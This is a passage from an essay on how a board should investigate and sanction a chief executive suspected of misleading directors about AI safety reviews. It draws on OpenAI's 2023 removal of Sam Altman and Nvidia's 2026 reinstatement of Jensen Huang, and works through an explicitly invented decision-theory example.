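| Loss of pay | Cancels a bonus or an award of shares | Indifference to getting facts right | The conduct of someone too rich to notice |
| Loss of board seat | Leaves him as chief executive without a director's vote | His influence over who supervises him | His control of information |
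| Removal of safety decisions | Gives someone else the power to approve releases and report on them | The directors' dependence on his word about safety | His dishonesty about other matters |
| Suspension during an inquiry | Puts a deputy in charge for a fixed time | The risk that he will delete records or lean on witnesses | Nothing permanently |
| Dismissal without cause | Ends his employment and pays what the contract promises | The loss of trust, without proof of misconduct | The unfairness of paying someone who may have lied |
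| Dismissal for cause | Ends his employment for misconduct that the contract defines, usually with loss of severance pay or shares | The loss of trust, and any reward for lying | A shortage of evidence, because he may sue |

The directors should have the false statement corrected whatever else they decide, since people may still be relying on it. The correction should go to the board and to the staff and investors who heard the statement.

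When a board reprimands a leader, it should identify the misleading statement, explain what the leader should have checked, and state what will happen if the leader does it again. It should keep a record of the reprimand, because a later board may need to know that the leader had already been warned.

The strongest measure short of dismissal is to take safety decisions away from the leader. The leader can keep raising money and selling products, while a head of safety and the review panel decide what is ready for release. The directors control the head of safety's job and pay. This arrangement suits a gifted chief executive whom the directors distrust only on safety. It fails if the executive can cut the safety team's budget or persuade others that a launch doesn't count as a release and so doesn't need their approval.

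Dismissal without cause is quick because the directors need not prove anything, which is why McDonald's chose it for Steve Easterbrook. Contracts often define cause narrowly, as a serious crime, fraud or wilful misconduct, and a lawyer could argue for months about whether a false report on a safety review qualifies. A board can avoid that argument by listing such reports as cause in the contract when it hires the chief executive. The candidate is unlikely to object, since refusing would look strange.

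### When clearer rules are enough

A change of policy is enough when the leader did not know what he was supposed to tell the directors. The launch of ChatGPT may be such a case. OpenAI's staff regarded it as a minor research release, and no publicly known rule required Altman to tell the board about such releases. One reader of the forum post suggested looking at what else the directors were discussing at the time. Leaving out ChatGPT would look very odd if their meetings covered matters as small as buying a coffee machine, but not if they met once a year to talk about solvency. Either way, a list of the launches that a chief executive must report in advance would prevent a repeat.

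According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, directors were surprised to learn that Altman personally owned the $175 million OpenAI Startup Fund, and he said that he did not benefit from it. *OpenAI Helen Toner Speaks* reports, after a request for clarification, that Altman withheld information about the fund and ChatGPT but did not lie about either. If he simply hadn't thought his ownership of the fund important, a strict rule on disclosing interests would deal with an omission like this.

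Altman allegedly reported three approvals for GPT-4 features when there had been only one, and no unclear rule would explain that error. If he knew the true number, he could have misreported it on a new form too. Toner also says that the problems were long-standing and that the directors had been trying to improve their procedures before the autumn of 2023. If so, they had already tried changing the rules.

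Fairness to the leader also depends on clear rules. Korbak and colleagues, the three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in autumn 2026, wrote that if conduct can be normal one month and grounds for dismissal the next, everyone is "left guessing where the line is". A chief executive could reasonably make the same complaint if punished for omitting information the directors had never asked for.

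OpenAI's treatment of the three researchers also suggests how strict it should be with its leader. Its security team asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some had set their chats with an outside researcher to disappear, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. A week later the company dismissed them over an alleged breach of trust, which they dispute. A company that searches researchers' phones and dismisses them over trust should be at least as strict with its chief executive, because the directors depend far more on the chief executive's word.

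### A worked example

The best choice depends on how sure the directors are that the leader has knowingly misled people about safety. To illustrate this with invented figures, let p be the probability that the leader has done so. Losses are in arbitrary units and include harm to the public as well as to the company.

- Keeping the leader costs 6p. This is nothing if he is honest and 6 if he isn't, because he will probably mislead the directors again about something that matters.
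- Independent controls cost 1 + 2p. Moving safety decisions to someone else causes some delay and friction whether or not he is honest, and a dishonest leader will get round some of the controls.
- Dismissal costs 4(1 − p). If he is honest, the company has lost a good leader for nothing. If he isn't, the cost is zero, which is generous, since even a deserved dismissal disrupts a company.

When p is 0.25, keeping him without controls and imposing controls both have an expected loss of 1.5. When p is 0.5, controls and dismissal both have an expected loss of 2. The directors should therefore take no action if p is below 0.25, impose controls if it is between 0.25 and 0.5, and dismiss him if it is above 0.5.

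Suppose the directors start with a probability p of 0.10 that the leader is deceitful, or odds of 1 to 9. They then prove that he told them something false. An honest leader might have said the same thing because a subordinate misinformed him. Assume that a deceitful leader has a 40% chance of making such a statement in a given year and an honest one has a 10% chance. The statement is then four times as likely to come from a deceitful leader, so the odds rise to 4 to 9 and p rises to 4/13, or about 0.31. A second such statement raises the odds to 16 to 9 and p to 0.64.

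| False statements proved | p | Keep him | Controls | Dismiss him | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 3.6 | Keep him |
| One | 0.31 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 2.8 | Controls |
| Two | 0.64 | 3.8 | 2.3 | 1.4 | Dismiss him |
| Three | 0.88 | 5.3 | 2.8 | 0.5 | Dismiss him |

The example needs two false statements only because the evidence about each is such a weak guide to what he knew. An email showing that he read the panel's refusal the day before might be 50 times more likely to turn up if he was lying than if he was not. That email would raise p from 0.10 to 0.85, so when the directors have good evidence of a single deliberate lie, the example leads to the same decision as the strict rule.

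The calculation also assumes that the two statements are independent, meaning that an honest leader's first mistake does not make a second more likely. This is often untrue. If the same confused subordinate briefed him both times, an honest leader who passed on one error could easily pass on another. If a deceitful leader is then only 1.5 times as likely as an honest one to make the second statement, p is 0.40 after both statements and controls remain the best choice. Dismissal becomes the better choice only if that ratio is at least 2.25.

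Unverified complaints are even weaker evidence. Suppose a colleague reports a leader's false statement 90% of the time, and someone complains by mistake 10% of the time when the leader has said nothing false. A complaint is then only about 2.3 times as likely if the leader is deceitful as if he isn't (42% versus 18%). One complaint raises p to 0.21, at which the directors should take no action, and two independent complaints raise it to 0.38.

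Independence matters even more as complaints accumulate. During the trial, Elon Musk's lawyer cited seven former OpenAI officials who said Altman wasn't trustworthy, according to the broadcaster DW. In the example, seven independent complaints would put p at 0.98, but seven people repeating the same story would leave it at 0.21. The real witnesses fall between these two cases, since several had experiences of their own but some had compared notes or relied on the same screenshots. A board should therefore count incidents and first-hand sources rather than everyone who has heard about them.

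The losses that dismissal would cause can affect the decision as much as the evidence does. If the company has no successor and its staff may walk out, dismissal might add 2 to the expected loss even when the leader is guilty. The directors should then prefer controls until p reaches 0.83, so two proven false statements would no longer be enough to justify dismissal. If dismissal adds 3 or more, it is never better than controls, even if the directors are certain of the leader's guilt. A chief executive can create this situation by making sure that nobody is ready to replace him, which a board can prevent by preparing a successor.

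Controls may also be weaker than the example assumes. If a dishonest leader could evade most of them, so that their expected loss was 1 + 4p, they would never be the best choice. The directors should then dismiss him if p is above 0.4 and otherwise keep him. If instead a lie is twice as dangerous, so that keeping the leader has an expected loss of 12p, controls are already as good as doing nothing when p is 0.10, before anyone has accused him. For a company whose models might do very serious harm, that is a good argument for placing every chief executive under independent controls, which fits Toner's remark about not relying on one person.

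The example also puts an upper limit on the value of an inquiry. In this simple model, directors who knew for certain whether the leader had lied would incur no loss, because they would keep an honest leader and dismiss a dishonest one. Certainty is therefore worth the expected loss from the best choice they could make without it, which is 0.6 when p is 0.10 and peaks at 2 when p is 0.5. A few weeks of investigation are most valuable when the directors are torn, although that is also when they are most likely to want to settle the matter quickly.

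### What the directors should do, and in what order

The directors should start by securing the records, before the leader learns of the inquiry. An outside law firm can copy the review panel's approvals, the board's papers and the leader's company messages, and then order everyone involved to keep what they have, including chats on personal phones. If the doubtful review concerns a model that people are using, the panel should check the model that week to protect the public, whatever the inquiry finds.

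The board should then give the inquiry to directors with no stake in the result. They should not owe their careers to the leader or have made the complaint, and their lawyers should not be the ones who normally work for management. Long service can also be a problem, as the chipmaker Nvidia recently found.

Nvidia's directors accepted the resignation of their chief executive, Jensen Huang, on 11 November 2026 after reports of extramarital affairs, including one with a woman suspected of spying for China. The allegations did not concern AI safety, and President Donald Trump has said the government has no evidence that Huang broke the law. Nvidia's chair said on 17 November that the board did not intend to reinstate him, but it voted to do so on 22 November, according to Observer's *Why Nvidia’s Board Reversed Course and Brought Jensen Huang Back as CEO* (2026). Four of the ten directors had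 served since the 1990s, according to The Korea Times' *Nvidia board joins Jensen Huang under scrutiny after reinstating embattled CEO* (2026). Nada Kakabadse, a professor of governance at Henley Business School, told the newspaper that directors should serve at most eight years because after that they are no longer really independent.

The directors should write down the questions before the lawyers start work. If a leader is accused of making a false safety claim, they should ask what the leader said, whether it was false, whether it was material, what the leader knew, and whether the leader corrected it. An investigation can be narrow if it addresses the question that matters. Observer notes that Nvidia's committee was looking into whether a foreign intelligence service had targeted Huang, and that the company's statement did not mention any inquiry by the committee into a reported relationship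 with a colleague.

The leader must have a chance to answer. The board should show him the statement he is accused of making and the main documents, and give him several days to respond with his own lawyer's help. If the directors fear that he will use those days to pressure witnesses or rally support, they can suspend him on full pay, as Market Basket's directors did with Arthur T. Demoulas. Staff may see a suspension as a disguised dismissal, but announcing an end date helps. Two or three weeks should usually be enough to settle a question as narrow as whether a panel approved a release.

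The board should have written findings before it reaches a verdict, and they should distinguish what the lawyers have established from what they only think likely. Nvidia's board declared itself "satisfied" with Huang's candour while its committee was still investigating, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia board’s Jensen Huang reversal raises doubts about independence, critics say*. "The board has reached its verdict before the evidence is in," Kakabadse said. The directors may have had good private reasons, and they promised that the investigation would continue. But if the committee finds that Huang misled them, they will have to contradict themselves or keep quiet.

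Before directors announce a dismissal, they need a successor who knows the reasons for it, agrees with them and is willing to defend them to angry colleagues. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023, it named Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. Within days the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, and she signed an employee letter calling for Altman's reinstatement and the board's resignation. Directors can prepare without alerting anyone by routinely reviewing possible successors every year.

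Last, the directors should publish their reasons on the day they act, with dates and at least one example that outsiders can understand. Achiam thought that OpenAI's directors owed everyone with a stake in the company a clear and convincing explanation, even if dismissal was the right choice. If the leader stays, the directors could explain in a short notice that he gave the board a wrong figure, has corrected it and no longer approves releases. Staff would then know that the directors check what leaders tell them.

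Where the leader controls the votes, as at Meta and very probably at xAI's parent company, the directors can't make a dismissal last. They can still preserve the records, ask the five questions and put the answers in the minutes. If the leader refuses to correct a false statement or accept controls, they can resign and explain why, which would give investors and regulators a reason to investigate.

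### OpenAI in November 2023

OpenAI's directors did only part of this. They had lawyers and some of the evidence, in Sutskever's memo and Murati's screenshots. But they did not hear Altman's side, publish any findings, or give examples in their public explanation, and Murati was not committed to replacing him. Toner says they had been discussing his dismissal for more than a month, which would have been long enough for a narrow inquiry. They also acted while investors were arranging to buy employees' shares, and *OpenAI Helen Toner Speaks* reasonably asks why they chose that moment.

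Finding disinterested directors would have been hard on a board of six, and easier on a larger one. Altman was the subject of the complaint, and Brockman was his close ally. Sutskever had written the case for dismissal. Toner was the target of one alleged lie, and McCauley could testify to whether it was false. That left only Adam D'Angelo. The directors could have had an outside law firm establish the facts and kept the final vote for themselves. Dismissing Altman would still have required the votes of all four directors who voted against him.

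Emmett Shear, who briefly ran OpenAI, asked the directors why they had removed Altman and wrote that it was not over "any specific disagreement on safety", as *Sam Altman’s Second Coming Sparks New Fears of the AI Apocalypse* reports. The directors had lost trust in what Altman told them, so their case depended on whether his statements were false and whether he knew it. They could have tested two of the statements fairly easily by checking the review panel's records on the GPT-4 features and asking Jason Kwon about GPT-4 Turbo.

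If the directors treat these as two independent complaints that they have not yet verified, p is 0.38 in the worked example and controls are the better choice. If the records and Kwon had confirmed that both statements were false, p would have been 0.64 and dismissal would have been the better choice, provided there was a willing successor. Adding a loss of 2 for a likely walkout makes controls the better choice again. A director who began with p at 0.05 would have reached only 0.46 after two proven false statements. These numbers are all invented, and none is an estimate of whether Altman lied. The example suggests that reasonable directors could have disagreed about dismissing him on what they knew that November, but that they had much less reason to disagree about checking the statements.

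Toner could answer that controls had little chance of working. Altman was the board's main source of information, earlier attempts to improve procedures had not solved the problem, and two executives thought he would not change. If she is right, the middle option is ruled out and the threshold for dismissal falls to 0.4, or to 0.6 if the added harm of a walkout is counted. Altman's supporters would reply that the directors never tried the obvious control, getting approvals straight from the panel, and no public evidence shows that they did.

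Suspending Altman for two weeks might also have failed, since he would have had the same friends and Microsoft could have offered the same jobs. But the directors would have been asking employees to wait for an answer instead of accepting a final decision without reasons, and Satya Nadella would have had something to tell his customers. Murati, who wanted a fuller justification, might have been willing to run the company until the lawyers finished.

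OpenAI's current directors could still do the simplest part of the inquiry, which is to check the statement about the three features by comparing the minutes of that winter 2022 meeting with the panel's record of approvals. Both documents should still exist. If WilmerHale has already compared them, its lawyers can tell the directors the result. If the two don't match, the directors should ask Altman what he knew at the time and write down his answer.
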